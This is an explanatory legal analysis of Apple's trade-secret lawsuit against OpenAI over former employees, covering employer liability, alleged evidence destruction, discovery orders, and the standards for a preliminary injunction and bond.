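The evidence connects most strongly to OpenAI itself through Tan, who runs OpenAI's hardware work and interviewed candidates for it. Largely because of him, Apple has a clearly stronger case against OpenAI than xAI had when it lost in June. But much of the new evidence since July is about what people had on their computers. Apple has given only one fairly detailed account of someone using its files at OpenAI, and that use was in a circuit simulation, far from a finished product.

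### How a company becomes liable for a stolen secret

A company can only learn or do things through people, so courts have to decide whose knowledge and actions count as the company's.

In the simplest case, the rival bicycle maker's managers knowingly set their ovens by the stolen spreadsheet. The rival is then liable for its own use of the secret, even if nobody there asked the engineer to steal anything. It is also liable if its managers had reason to know the temperatures were stolen, so they can't protect it by avoiding obvious questions. If they reasonably believed the engineer had worked out the temperatures herself, they have done nothing wrong, but they lose that excuse once the first maker writes to tell them about the spreadsheet. Apple gave OpenAI its first list of secrets on 3 August, so OpenAI would find it hard to plead ignorance if its engineers used anything on that list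 afterwards.

A company can also be liable through a senior officer. If the rival's head of engineering interviews a current employee of the first maker and gets her to reveal the oven temperatures, the rival can be liable even if nobody else there knows. Courts generally treat what an officer does and learns on the job as the company's own conduct and knowledge.

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law that American courts often follow, makes an exception for facts that the officer has a duty to someone else to keep secret. OpenAI may therefore not automatically be treated as knowing what Tan remembers from Apple. The exception would help OpenAI much less if he used those memories to get new secrets out of a candidate, because he would have been doing that on OpenAI's behalf.

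Finally, under a rule called *respondeat superior*, an employer is usually responsible for wrongs its employees commit as part of their work, even if it knew nothing about them. If the engineer secretly uses the spreadsheet to design frames for the rival, the rival may have to pay. Unless someone at the rival had encouraged her, it probably wouldn't be responsible for her copying the spreadsheet on her last evening in her old job, because she didn't work for it yet. The DTSA doesn't mention this rule, but federal courts have often applied it to trade-secret claims.

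### Why Tan matters more than Liu

Apple has better evidence against Liu than against Tan, but Liu was an ordinary member of OpenAI's technical staff. Apple's complaint doesn't identify a manager at OpenAI who told him to download files or knew that he had. Apple alleges that OpenAI employees celebrated the prohibited access to its data and did nothing to stop it, but the only celebration it describes is Liu's "LOL" message, and the colleague who replied still worked at Apple.

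To hold OpenAI liable for the downloads, Apple would therefore mostly have to rely on an employer's responsibility for what its staff do. The timing helps Apple, since Liu allegedly took the files after he had joined OpenAI, while he was developing hardware there. OpenAI can reply that it hired him to design electronics, not to get into his former employer's network. That defense might not be enough, because employees sometimes do their jobs by forbidden means, but Apple would have to show that the downloads were connected to his work.

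OpenAI's innocent explanation for the downloads, that Liu was fetching the files for his old team at Apple, would also mean he wasn't doing it for OpenAI.

OpenAI would find it much harder to distance itself from Tan. Interviewing hardware engineers is part of a chief hardware officer's job, so if he got a candidate to reveal a secret, OpenAI acquired it during the interview. As a former vice president of product design at Apple, he would also have been more likely than most interviewers to recognise that something like a battery supplier's name was confidential.

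Apple gives three reasons in its complaint for saying that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that it was acquiring confidential information:

- OpenAI had Apple's internal departure procedures and passed them on to recruits.
- Apple employees whom OpenAI had recently hired tried to avoid detection.
- OpenAI's senior leaders knew about Apple's confidentiality and exclusivity arrangements with its partners.

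Tan is central to the first and third. He allegedly kept or obtained the procedures, and Apple names him among the executives who knew what its metal-finishing partner had agreed to. If a jury accepts his explanations, Apple will lose much of its argument about what OpenAI knew.

That argument is also incomplete, because the departure procedures don't show that OpenAI knew it had received a particular secret. They show only that OpenAI knew Apple's employees had duties of confidentiality, which any company that hires engineers from a competitor knows.

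If Apple could prove the metal-finishing allegation, the evidence would reach OpenAI itself and not only individual employees. OpenAI would be liable for something the company had arranged, and Apple would have shown use as well as knowledge.

### What xAI failed to show

OpenAI had won a similar case less than four weeks before Apple sued. On 15 June, Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's lawsuit for the second time, this time without letting xAI amend it. She found that xAI had still not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees, according to *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* (Moreno, 2026).

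xAI's original complaint was broad. It accused OpenAI of poaching several employees and encouraging them to steal information, including source code. In her February order, Lin wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" but to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, as Bloomberg Law reported. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) summarised her conclusion as being that xAI had sued the wrong party, even if the employees' alleged thefts were significant.

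xAI then asked for a six-month pause to investigate. Lin refused, saying that it should have investigated the facts properly before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

The amended complaint that Lin dismissed in June relied heavily on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI who had applied to join OpenAI. Lin ruled that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information about xAI's chatbot, Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had asked Li about his work, but Lin called this "a routine part of the hiring process". She wrote that "without more", it didn't support an inference that OpenAI had induced him to reveal anything secret, as quoted in MLex's *Musk's xAI loses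 US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026).

The law firm Beck Reed Riden wrote in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* that xAI also never alleged that OpenAI had received the stolen material or incorporated it into anything.

Apple has alleged something on each of these points, although its support for them varies a lot:

| What xAI lacked | What Apple alleges | Apple's support for it |
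|---|---|---|
| OpenAI induced a candidate to reveal secrets | Interviewers asked for parts, prototypes and CAD material, and Tan asked about plans for an unannounced product | Written requests for the items, but no named witness to Tan's question |
| OpenAI's interviewers knew they might be hearing secrets | Tan and other interviewers had worked at Apple and used its code names | Their careers are easy to prove, but OpenAI says a website listed Apple's code names |
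| OpenAI received or used the secrets | A partner ran Apple's metal-finishing process for OpenAI, and Liu used Apple's circuit designs there | No named partner or date for the first; forensic evidence for the second |

The written requests are probably the "more" that Lin was looking for. An engineer asked to describe a battery project could lawfully answer by explaining how he approaches problems. But bringing a recent prototype would probably show the interviewer something his employer wanted to keep secret. OpenAI replies that Tan asked only for shipped parts, which would weaken this point considerably if it is true of all the requests.

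Apple's other advantage is that Liu worked for OpenAI when he allegedly took the files. Li was only a candidate, so xAI would have found it much harder to hold OpenAI responsible for him as an employer.

Apple said on 3 August that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level", Law360 reported. Lin wasn't persuaded by eight departures from xAI. Eleven or more people with Apple files would make a coincidence less likely, but Apple would still need to show that someone at OpenAI encouraged them or that they used the files in their work.

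New employers often make the argument OpenAI made against xAI. The Chinese phone maker Oppo made it in October 2025, after Apple accused a former employee of stealing secrets when he moved to Oppo. Oppo asked to be dropped from the case because Apple hadn't alleged that Oppo had received any of the secrets, according to Law360's *Apple Inc. v. Shi et al* (2025). Apple's lawyers therefore had good reason to include allegations about OpenAI's own conduct in this complaint.

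OpenAI can still cite the xAI ruling, but it is now less useful. One district judge's decision doesn't bind another, and Lin was deciding only whether a complaint was sufficient to proceed. OpenAI has withdrawn its motion asking Davila to decide the same issue about Apple's complaint. The dispute is now over what Apple can prove with documents and testimony that xAI never got.

### The alleged destruction of evidence

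On 31 August Apple told the court that OpenAI was actively destroying evidence, Axios reported. Apple also claimed that a laptop proved a former employee had accessed and used Apple's files for OpenAI (Washenko, 2026, *Apple adds more allegations to its trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI*).

OpenAI filed its opposition to the injunction on the same day and called Apple's allegations a "witch hunt". It was responding to Apple's request from early August, so the filing shouldn't be read as an answer to the new accusation. Bot Mutiny reported that Liu also gave the court a declaration about the wiping of devices.

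The most specific public evidence of destruction is a text exchange from June 2026. *Apple Claims OpenAI Took 481 Trade Secrets in Amended Lawsuit* (Qureshi, 2026) reports that Liu allegedly told the colleague who had followed him to OpenAI that she should wipe personal devices, and that she agreed. Apple says this shows that they deliberately destroyed important evidence before anyone handed over laptops for inspection.

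The messages are damaging for Liu, but they don't prove quite as much as Apple says. An agreement to wipe a device doesn't prove that anyone wiped it, although a forensic examiner can often tell whether and when that happened. If they did wipe the devices, that would suggest the devices held something they didn't want Apple to find, but it wouldn't show which files they had or that either of them had used a file at OpenAI.

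The date of the June messages also matters, because people have to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably foresee litigation. An engineer who finds old Apple files on her home computer and deletes them may be doing roughly what Apple would want if no lawsuit is expected, but the same deletion may be unlawful if she expects one. The messages came before Apple sued but four months after its lawyers had emailed OpenAI about former employees keeping confidential information. OpenAI's general counsel received that email, so Apple can argue that the company should have told its hardware staff to keep everything. It is less clear what Liu himself had been told by June.

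If Apple proves that evidence is gone, Davila will have to decide who should bear the consequences. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets him take steps to repair the damage if a party failed to take reasonable care of electronic evidence that can't be replaced. He can tell the jury to assume that the lost files were unfavourable to that party only if it meant to keep them from the other side. Apple might be able to prove that intent for Liu. To prove it for OpenAI, Apple would need more, such as evidence that managers knew about the wiping or told people to do it, because two employees texting each other about personal devices could equally have been hiding things from their employer.

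### What the discovery orders opened up

By October, Davila had called Apple's preservation concerns "well-taken" in an order about the timing of discovery. The remark was not a finding that anyone had destroyed evidence.

In the same order, dated 13 October, the judge granted only part of what Apple wanted. Bot Mutiny reports that the defendants had to respond quickly to a limited set of requests for records, and that Apple could take sworn testimony from three individuals and from OpenAI and io as companies. Developpez.com's *Un juge américain a ordonné à OpenAI de lui remettre les enregistrements* (2026) reports that the order covered private messages and records of OpenAI's interviews with former Apple employees, but left some broader requests for technical information unresolved.

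The testimony from the companies could be especially useful to Apple. When a party questions a company under Rule 30(b)(6), the company must choose someone to speak for it and prepare that person with the information reasonably available to it. The witness can't just say that another department handled recruiting. Apple can ask what OpenAI told interviewers about other companies' secrets, who wrote the request for prototypes, and what OpenAI did after the February email. If OpenAI gave its staff clear warnings, its witness can also say so under oath.

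The interview records could show that a candidate disclosed secret information to OpenAI. Apple now infers this from the files a candidate opened before the interview. A slide from a "Technical Deep Dive" presentation with an Apple circuit diagram would be much stronger evidence, but Apple would still have to show that the diagram was secret and that the interviewers had reason to know it was.

Apple needs the technical information mainly to prove that OpenAI used its trade secrets. It can't tell from interview notes whether OpenAI's speaker contains an Apple power circuit. Leaving some requests for that information open was reasonable so early in the case, because OpenAI's unreleased designs are what a competitor would most like to see. But it made the first round of discovery better suited to investigating OpenAI's hiring than its products.

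In late October, Davila ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details about its recruitment practices and its employees' use of devices and tools, according to AppleInsider. Device records can show that an employee had Apple files, and tool records might also show that the employee used them, since an engineer who opens an Apple file in OpenAI's design software has probably started to use it.

Apple is in a much better position than xAI was at the same stage, because Judge Davila has ordered OpenAI to produce evidence early. In xAI's case, Judge Lin wouldn't wait while xAI looked for evidence on its own.

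### Apple's November filing

On 30 November, Apple asked Davila for permission to amend its complaint to add more serious allegations against Tan and Liu. These allegations are only Apple's account, and Davila had not ruled on the request as of 2 December, according to Faisal.

#### Tan's laptop

According to Apple, Tan copied his work MacBook onto a personal MacBook Air in late January 2024, when he had less than two weeks left at the company. The copy allegedly included tens of thousands of confidential files and his entire work email account. Faisal reports that among the files were:

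- presentations with mock-ups of possible future products
- breakdowns of what each component cost, across several generations of products
- presentations on pricing and strategy
- lists of employees' salaries and performance ratings

Claims Journal reported that Apple now also says OpenAI appears to have stolen secrets about product strategy, costs and sales, and personnel. These new categories closely match the files on Tan's laptop, so the laptop alone may account for much of the increase from 104 secrets to 481.

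Apple says Tan used Migration Assistant, a Mac program that moves files from one computer to another. The defendants say iCloud copied the files by accident. iCloud syncs files in the background once someone has turned it on, whereas a person has to start Migration Assistant deliberately. The two also leave different traces, so forensic experts have a good chance of determining which one copied the files.

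If Apple is right, Tan's own testimony will also be less credible. In a sworn statement on 30 August, he said he had taken "diligent steps" to remove all Apple information from his personal devices. Apple calls this "plainly false". The copying doesn't prove that he lied, because he could have copied the files in 2024 and deleted them later. But Apple also alleges that he tried to hide what he had done, and OpenAI needs jurors to believe him about the interviews.

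The laptop is weaker evidence against OpenAI itself, because Tan still worked for Apple in January 2024. OpenAI didn't announce that it was buying io until May 2025, about 16 months later, so his rank at OpenAI doesn't make the company responsible for the copying. Apple says, however, that io was OpenAI's hardware vehicle from the start, and that Tan met with OpenAI or its collaborators in the months before he left. If OpenAI was already working with him and knew he was bringing files, the dates would matter much less.

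Otherwise Apple has to show what happened to the files after Tan joined OpenAI. A recruiter could use a list of salaries and ratings to decide which Apple engineers to approach and how much to offer them. If Tan's team did this, it would count as use by OpenAI, even if nothing from the files ended up in a device. The reports of the filing don't describe anyone doing this, and ratings from early 2024 would have been getting out of date by the time OpenAI did much of its hiring.

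#### Liu's circuit simulations

The new allegation against Liu is more important for the case against OpenAI, because it concerns the use of Apple's confidential material. Apple's experts examined a MacBook he had used at Apple. According to Qureshi, Apple says they found that he had downloaded confidential circuit schematics onto personal and work systems, and that at OpenAI he ran the designs in LTspice, a standard circuit simulator.

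Engineers simulate a circuit to see how it will behave before they have it built. Suppose Liu was designing the power supply for a speaker. He could have loaded an Apple design that he knew worked, changed a few components and simulated the result. The final circuit might not look much like Apple's, but the simulation could still have saved OpenAI weeks of testing. Running such a simulation would probably count as using the trade secret, even if OpenAI later dropped the design.

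This is also the sort of conduct an employer is most likely to be responsible for. Simulating circuits is a normal part of an electrical engineer's job, so if Liu did it for an OpenAI project, OpenAI couldn't easily dismiss it as a private matter. The strength of the evidence would depend heavily on where and why he ran the simulations. A file on an OpenAI server, linked to one of its products, would be strong evidence, while an experiment on the old Apple laptop that he never showed anyone would be much weaker.

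Apple says Liu then trained an AI agent to run simulations using Apple's engineering methods, and argues that this increases the risk of its secrets spreading through OpenAI. That worry is reasonable if other engineers had access to the agent, since they could benefit from Apple's work without seeing an Apple file. They also wouldn't know where the agent's methods came from, so Apple would struggle to show that they knowingly used a secret. The agent adds less to Apple's case if only Liu used it.

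Apple also points out that he used a tool at OpenAI with the same name as one of Apple's internal engineering applications. This doesn't prove much unless the code matches as well, because an engineer might rebuild a familiar tool from scratch and keep the old name out of habit.

Beck Reed Riden expected proof of use to be among the "thorniest questions" in AI trade-secret cases, and Lin never had to rule on it. Apple has now described a program, a type of file and an engineer, considerably more than it had in July, but it still hasn't publicly identified an OpenAI product that contains one of its secrets.

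OpenAI responded to the filing by pointing to its countersuit, in which its lawyers compared working at Apple to being stuck in the Hotel California. That response addresses how Apple treats people who leave, but it doesn't explain the simulations. OpenAI's own claims will also have to meet the same standard, since Apple isn't liable just because it rehired Employee X.

If Davila allows the amendment, Apple will have seven days to file the new complaint, and the defendants will then have 30 days to respond.

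## Is an injunction needed if OpenAI has promised not to use the information?

Apple itself says that before it asked Davila for an injunction, OpenAI had agreed to stop using Apple's information. OpenAI could therefore object that the order would only forbid what it had already promised not to do.

A promise not to use the information usually isn't enough to defeat a request for an injunction, and in April another judge in the same court refused to rely on a similar promise from OpenAI. But Apple still needed evidence that it would probably suffer harm without an injunction. Harm was probably the weaker part of its motion, because in August its evidence that Liu had taken files was much stronger than its evidence that OpenAI was building anything with them.

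### The five requests

After it sued, Apple wrote to OpenAI that it would ask for an injunction unless OpenAI agreed to five things, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple moves for preliminary injunction in OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit*:

1. No longer open or use confidential information belonging to Apple.
2. End any use or disclosure that was already under way.
3. Keep everything that might be evidence.
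4. Submit devices, online storage, email, Slack and other places where people keep files to forensic inspection.
5. Search its own systems for confidential material from Apple.

Apple says OpenAI accepted the first three, but the companies couldn't agree on the inspections or the search. This is probably accurate, since saying that OpenAI had already agreed to stop doesn't help Apple. OpenAI could have agreed to end any use of the information while believing there was none, so its agreement isn't an admission.

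OpenAI could make those three promises without showing Apple anything. The inspections and the search would have helped show whether OpenAI was keeping its promises. That matters even if OpenAI's managers were sincere, because they can't stop using an Apple file if they don't know that an engineer has copied it into a design folder.

OpenAI's lawyer Patrick Curran explained the disagreement in a 20 July email to Apple's lawyers, quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Responds to Apple's Lawsuit and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). He wrote that Apple first had to say which secrets it was suing over, since nobody could design a search around a phrase like "Apple confidential information". He also complained that Apple couldn't say whether it wanted hundreds of OpenAI employees to fill out questionnaires.

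Curran had a point about the search. Apple gave OpenAI its first list of secrets on 3 August, the day it asked for the injunction, so the two sides couldn't have negotiated a search based on that list beforehand. Apple did get a form of inspection in October, but The Dispute Index doesn't list a search of OpenAI's systems among the agreed terms.

### Apple's argument that the harm can't be undone

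Apple told the court that each day without an injunction let OpenAI build more of Apple's information into its hardware, making it "increasingly more difficult to unwind the harm". Apple was still making this argument in late August, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI's lawsuit delays cause more harm every day, says Apple* (2026).

The bicycle example shows how this could happen. Suppose the rival used the stolen spreadsheet to set its ovens last spring. Its engineers then adjusted the temperatures by a few degrees, wrote the new settings into a manual and ordered racks to suit them. Nobody has opened the spreadsheet since. The rival can honestly promise never to look at it again, but every frame it makes still benefits from the first maker's four years of failed batches. To undo this, the rival would have to throw out the manual and start its own experiments, and its engineers would already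 know roughly which settings work.

A court could try to estimate the value of the benefit when it awarded damages. That would be fairly easy for a single battery design but much harder for something like a failure analysis, which might have saved OpenAI's engineers a few weeks on each of several parts without leaving any trace in the finished speaker. Apple and OpenAI also share suppliers, so a secret that reached one of them through OpenAI could spread to other customers.

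However, Apple assumes that OpenAI is using its information, and the Ninth Circuit doesn't let judges assume harm. In *Herb Reed Enterprises v. Florida Entertainment Management* (2013), a dispute over the name of the singing group The Platters, the court threw out an injunction because the trial judge had relied on general statements about lost control and goodwill instead of evidence.

In August, most of Apple's detailed evidence was about past conduct. According to Daring Fireball, Apple's motion describes Liu taking 37 documents in five sets of downloads, the last on 27 April. Apple says the files came from another company's cloud storage service, not iCloud, which makes it harder for OpenAI to explain them as files left over on a personal account. But the downloads had ended more than three months before Apple asked for the injunction. An order couldn't prevent them, so Apple had to show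 that someone was still likely to use or disclose what Liu took.

Apple strengthened its case afterwards. It told the court that Liu's old MacBook showed he had accessed and used its technology after joining OpenAI, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Apple OpenAI Fight Escalates With New MacBook Evidence*. Its more detailed allegation, that he ran Apple's circuit designs in a simulator, came at the end of November, when Davila no longer had a motion to decide. That allegation would have been Apple's best explanation of how its information was getting into OpenAI's hardware.

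Apple's delay also weakened its case for an injunction a little. The Ninth Circuit held in *Oakland Tribune v. Chronicle Publishing* (1985) that a long delay before seeking an injunction suggests that the harm isn't urgent. On 23 February, more than five months before the motion, Apple's lawyers had emailed OpenAI about former employees keeping Apple's information. Apple can reply that it was still investigating and that Liu's downloads continued into April. Most judges would probably accept that, but the delay is still hard to square with Apple's claim that the harm grows every day.

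### OpenAI's argument that an order would prevent nothing

In its August blog post, OpenAI called the injunction "completely unnecessary," saying it neither had nor wanted Apple's secrets. Curran had told Apple in July that it had "not articulated any basis" for one.

Axios reported that OpenAI's opposition brief of 31 August complained about Apple's careless security, which also bears on harm. Judges tend to give less weight to harm that a plaintiff could have avoided, and if former employees still have Apple's files because Apple didn't cut off their access, Apple could prevent some of the harm by fixing its systems. But that wouldn't recover files that people had already downloaded.

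Courts are suspicious of defendants who stop doing something once they have been sued, because a defendant could promise to stop, get the case dismissed and start again. Under the voluntary cessation doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a defendant who says that its own change of behaviour has made a case moot must show it is "absolutely clear" that the behaviour won't recur.

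The voluntary cessation doctrine doesn't quite fit OpenAI's position, because OpenAI says it never used Apple's secrets and so had nothing to stop. The doctrine also addresses whether there is still a live dispute to decide, while Apple had to prove separately that it was likely to suffer harm. Even if OpenAI's promise didn't make the motion moot, it could count as evidence that harm was unlikely. A judge would then have to decide how far to trust the promise.

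By October Davila had some reason to doubt OpenAI's promises. OpenAI had agreed in July to preserve evidence, among other things, but on 13 October he called Apple's concerns about preservation "well-taken", Law360 reported. Apple also said it received Liu's MacBook only after weeks of delay, according to Abdullahi. The text messages about wiping devices are weaker evidence on this point, because Liu and his colleague sent them in June, before OpenAI had promised anything.

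Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant the injunction the next day. He presumably knew about the July promises, because Apple had described them in its motion, so he probably didn't think they made an order pointless.

### How another judge treated OpenAI's promise

OpenAI had recently lost a similar argument in the same court. iyO, a startup developing an in-ear device that people talk to, sued OpenAI, io Products, Altman and Ive in June 2025. It said the name "io", which sounds exactly like its own, would confuse customers. That month, Judge Trina Thompson temporarily barred the defendants from using the name, and the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision in December.

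In early February 2026, OpenAI decided to drop the name. It proposed that the two sides either agree to end the temporary order or postpone further argument about an injunction until 2027. iyO refused, and Thompson granted it a preliminary injunction on 23 April. She explained why in *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

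OpenAI relied mainly on a sworn statement from Peter Welinder, one of its vice presidents. He said that after buying io, OpenAI had reviewed how it named its products and decided not to use "io" for any AI hardware. Thompson found that this wasn't enough to show that OpenAI wouldn't use the name later. She pointed out that the defendants had allegedly refused iyO's urgent requests to stop and had given up the name only after iyO sued.

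She was also unimpressed by how OpenAI had answered iyO's questions. iyO had found eight trademark applications for similar names, covering computer hardware, by a company called Weynorth Limited, and asked OpenAI for any documents about Weynorth. OpenAI objected to the requests without saying whether it was connected to the company. At the hearing in April, OpenAI told Thompson for the first time that Weynorth had abandoned the applications four days earlier. She refused to consider this because OpenAI had raised it too late.

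At the hearing, Thompson also called it a "red flag" that OpenAI's commitment seemed to last only until January 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using 'io' Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026). OpenAI had said it might launch its first hardware about a month after that.

Thompson's order doesn't bind Davila, but Apple could reasonably have used it to argue that OpenAI's promise wasn't enough. Thompson had rejected a sworn statement from a named executive about a simple decision. In August, OpenAI was offering Apple a promise in a letter and an unsigned blog post, and the decision they concerned was much more complicated.

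#### Where a trademark case differs

iyO had one large legal advantage that Apple lacks. Under a federal statute, a plaintiff who is likely to win a trademark claim gets a presumption of irreparable harm, which the defendant then has to rebut. Congress added it in 2020, after *Herb Reed*. Thompson relied on this presumption, and she let iyO keep it even though OpenAI complained that iyO hadn't produced documents about the investors it said it was losing. The DTSA contains no such presumption, so Apple would have had to prove the harm.

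iyO had also seen OpenAI use the name. OpenAI announced "io" to the world in May 2025, and Thompson only had to decide whether it might do so again. Apple hasn't publicly identified an OpenAI product that contains one of its secrets.

If OpenAI broke a promise not to use the name "io", the breach would be easy to spot because the name would appear on a box or a website. But if OpenAI used Apple's method for testing circuit boards, Apple might never find out. A promise alone therefore protects Apple less than it protected iyO, which is a good reason to want an order that includes some kind of inspection.

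On the other hand, an order against using Apple's confidential information is more likely to punish an innocent mistake than an order not to call a product "io", unless the judge defines that information carefully. Everyone at OpenAI can understand the order about the name, but an engineer who spent ten years at Apple may honestly not know which of the things she learned there are confidential.

Thompson's ruling doesn't address whether anyone stole secrets from iyO. iyO added trade-secret claims in March 2026 and named Tan as a defendant, according to MacTech's *Federal court issues preliminary injunction against OpenAI* (2026), but the injunction rests on the trademark claim. Apple therefore can't use the injunction as evidence that Tan has stolen secrets before.

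### What an order would cost OpenAI

OpenAI's promise weakens any claim that an injunction would cause it hardship. Thompson quoted the Ninth Circuit in *Polo Fashions v. Dick Bruhn* (1986), a case about counterfeit shirts: "If the defendants sincerely intend not to infringe, the injunction harms them little". The same reasoning applies to trade secrets. If OpenAI uses none of Apple's information, it can obey a ban on using it and keep building its speaker.

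This is mostly right, but an injunction would still burden OpenAI somewhat. OpenAI would have to explain the order to its engineers, and some of the 400 or so who came from Apple might avoid lawful ideas to be safe. It would also have to defend itself whenever Apple suspected a breach. This happened in the iyO case, where iyO asked Thompson to hold the defendants in contempt three weeks after she issued her temporary order. She refused, and OpenAI later said the episode had taken considerable resources. Thompson replied that the cost of defending a lawsuit over one's own infringement isn't a hardship that counts.

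That reply is less convincing before trial, when nobody has established any infringement. If Apple turns out to be wrong, the legal bills will have been a real cost to OpenAI. But they would be small for a company of its size, and it has to pay for most of the same lawyers with or without an injunction.

#### If OpenAI had to redo its designs

An injunction would do far more harm if OpenAI's designs do contain Apple's secrets, or if OpenAI couldn't rule this out. Lowenstein Sandler says an order could force OpenAI to pause, rework or abandon parts of its hardware programme, and expects that partners counting on the launch would also suffer.

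SiliconANGLE's *Apple sues OpenAI, former employees over alleged intellectual property theft* (2026) reports that OpenAI may be planning smart glasses and a lamp besides the doughnut-shaped speaker, and some analysts expect a phone. The later a product is in development, the more an order would disrupt it. Changing the finish on a speaker OpenAI was still sketching might delay it by a few weeks, but if OpenAI had already ordered the factory tooling, it might have to find a new supplier, approve new samples and repeat its durability tests.

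OpenAI seems to be fairly close to that point. Based on the launch date it gave in the iyO case, the speaker, or whichever device comes first, could go on sale around February 2027, about five months before the trial. Companies usually settle a device's design and begin preparing factories to make it well before launch, so OpenAI was probably making many of its final decisions about the device while Apple's motion was pending.

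This timing makes both sides' arguments stronger. Apple's secrets could be inside thousands of speakers before a jury hears the case, while OpenAI could miss its launch because of accusations it later disproves. A judge can reduce the second risk by forbidding only the use of particular secrets, so that OpenAI can still sell anything that doesn't depend on them.

A February launch also makes it less plausible that money could fully compensate Apple. Apple has sold smart speakers since 2018, though OpenAI's speaker may be too different from Apple's products to take many sales from Apple at first. Apple's complaint is largely about the years of work OpenAI would save on this device and later ones.

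#### The share sale

A company selling shares to the public in the United States has to tell investors about important lawsuits, so OpenAI would probably have to describe Apple's case even without an injunction. An injunction would make that description more damaging, because OpenAI would have to add that a judge had found at least serious support for Apple's claims.

Davila would have had little reason to count the embarrassment as a hardship, because it would come from his view of the evidence, not from being forbidden to use Apple's information. The direct financial stakes also look modest, since OpenAI paid about $6.5 billion for io, less than half of one per cent of the $1.4 trillion valuation it wants. But investors may expect the hardware to be worth much more than OpenAI paid for it, and a delay to the first device would give them a reason to doubt that.

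On the reported facts, a narrow ban on using the information seems justified. It would protect Apple against a harm that is hard to detect or reverse, and would barely burden OpenAI if OpenAI is telling the truth. The case for blocking the speaker altogether would have been much weaker in August, when Apple couldn't identify anything in the device that belonged to Apple.

### The bond

A plaintiff normally has to provide security for a preliminary injunction, usually a bond. Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge set the amount.

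The size of the bond matters because a defendant generally can't recover more than that for a mistaken order. Suppose a judge stops the rival bicycle maker from selling frames and sets a bond of $1 million. The rival loses $3 million in profits before a jury finds that the oven temperatures were in a textbook all along. It can recover only $1 million of that loss.

Nintendo lost a $15 million bond after getting an injunction against the Game Genie, a gadget that let players change Nintendo games. The injunction stopped the manufacturer, Lewis Galoob Toys, from selling the Game Genie in the United States for about a year. Nintendo then lost the case, and in 1994 the Ninth Circuit upheld an award of the entire bond to Galoob.

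A bond covering a delay to OpenAI's speaker could be much larger. If OpenAI expected to sell two million speakers a year at $300 each, a three-month delay would put off $150 million of sales. OpenAI's actual loss would be smaller, because it would put off the cost of making the speakers too and might sell many of them later. Apple could easily afford such a bond, so it would protect OpenAI without doing much to discourage Apple.

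OpenAI would have had trouble justifying a large bond against a simple ban on use, because it would have had to explain how it could lose millions of dollars by not using information it said it didn't have. Its best answer would have been that the ban was so vague that OpenAI might have to halt legitimate work to be safe, but that is an argument for a clearer order.

Judges in the Ninth Circuit can set the bond at zero if they see no realistic likelihood of harm to the defendant. Thompson required no bond from iyO, but that was because OpenAI and the other defendants hadn't asked for one.

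The Dispute Index mentions no bond in its summary of the October stipulation. The lack of a bond would be normal for an order both sides had agreed to, and OpenAI would struggle to argue later that Davila had wrongly imposed terms it had signed. If a jury clears OpenAI next July, the company will probably have to bear whatever the stipulation has cost it.

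## How far may an order reach into devices and jobs?

A ban on using Apple's information still has to be written in terms that the more than 400 former Apple employees at OpenAI can follow. Apple also wanted to search people's devices to check compliance.

A judge has much more power over stolen files than over people's careers. He can order an engineer to return files the engineer took, and can keep the engineer off a project if there is evidence of the taking. He can't keep hundreds of others from working on OpenAI's hardware because of what they remember, and Apple doesn't seem to have asked for that. The inspection was the weak point of Apple's request because it would have covered far more people's devices than two comparable orders from the same court.

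### What an order has to spell out

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d) requires a judge to describe what an injunction forbids without referring to the complaint or another document. The judge therefore can't just ban the use of the "trade secrets described in the plaintiff's complaint", according to a note on the legal site JD Supra.

Appeals courts do enforce the requirement that an injunction be specific. A judge in Texas ordered Stephen F. Austin State University to "preserve" its women's beach volleyball, bowling and golf teams during a lawsuit. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed with the university that the order wasn't specific enough. It was unclear, for example, whether the university could cut a team's travel budget.

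A precise order is harder to write for trade secrets, because making it public would reveal them. In *Henry Hope X-Ray Products v. Marron Carrel* (1982), the Ninth Circuit let a judge describe the secrets in a sealed document. A sealed list would protect Apple, but OpenAI's engineers couldn't read it, so they would have to follow instructions from OpenAI's lawyers that paraphrase it.

In *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2017), Judge Alsup got around the problem by defining the forbidden material as whatever the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded from Waymo and kept, whether or not it was secret. Levandowski had left Waymo with over 14,000 files. A judge could do the same with the 37 documents Apple says Liu took, since a list of file names reveals little, but this approach doesn't work for anything an engineer remembers.

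Davila himself has accepted looser wording. In *OOO Brunswick Rail Mgmt. v. Sultanov*, he temporarily barred two former employees from violating their employment agreements, IT policies and "duties of loyalty", so they had to read other documents to know what the order prohibited. But he issued it as an emergency order, before the defendants had responded and two weeks before a hearing. An injunction meant to last until trial would probably have needed to be more precise to survive an appeal.

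### Why a judge can't order people out of their jobs

The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a judge forbid actual or threatened misappropriation, but he can't use it to stop someone from taking a job. He can put conditions on the job, such as keeping an engineer away from one component, only if he has evidence of threatened misappropriation, not just of what the engineer knows. The order also can't conflict with a state law that protects people's freedom to work.

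That last limit makes California law relevant, even though Apple made no claim under the state's trade-secret statute. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that stop people from practising a lawful profession or trade, with a few exceptions, mainly for people who sell a business, so Apple couldn't have enforced a promise by Tan not to join a competitor.

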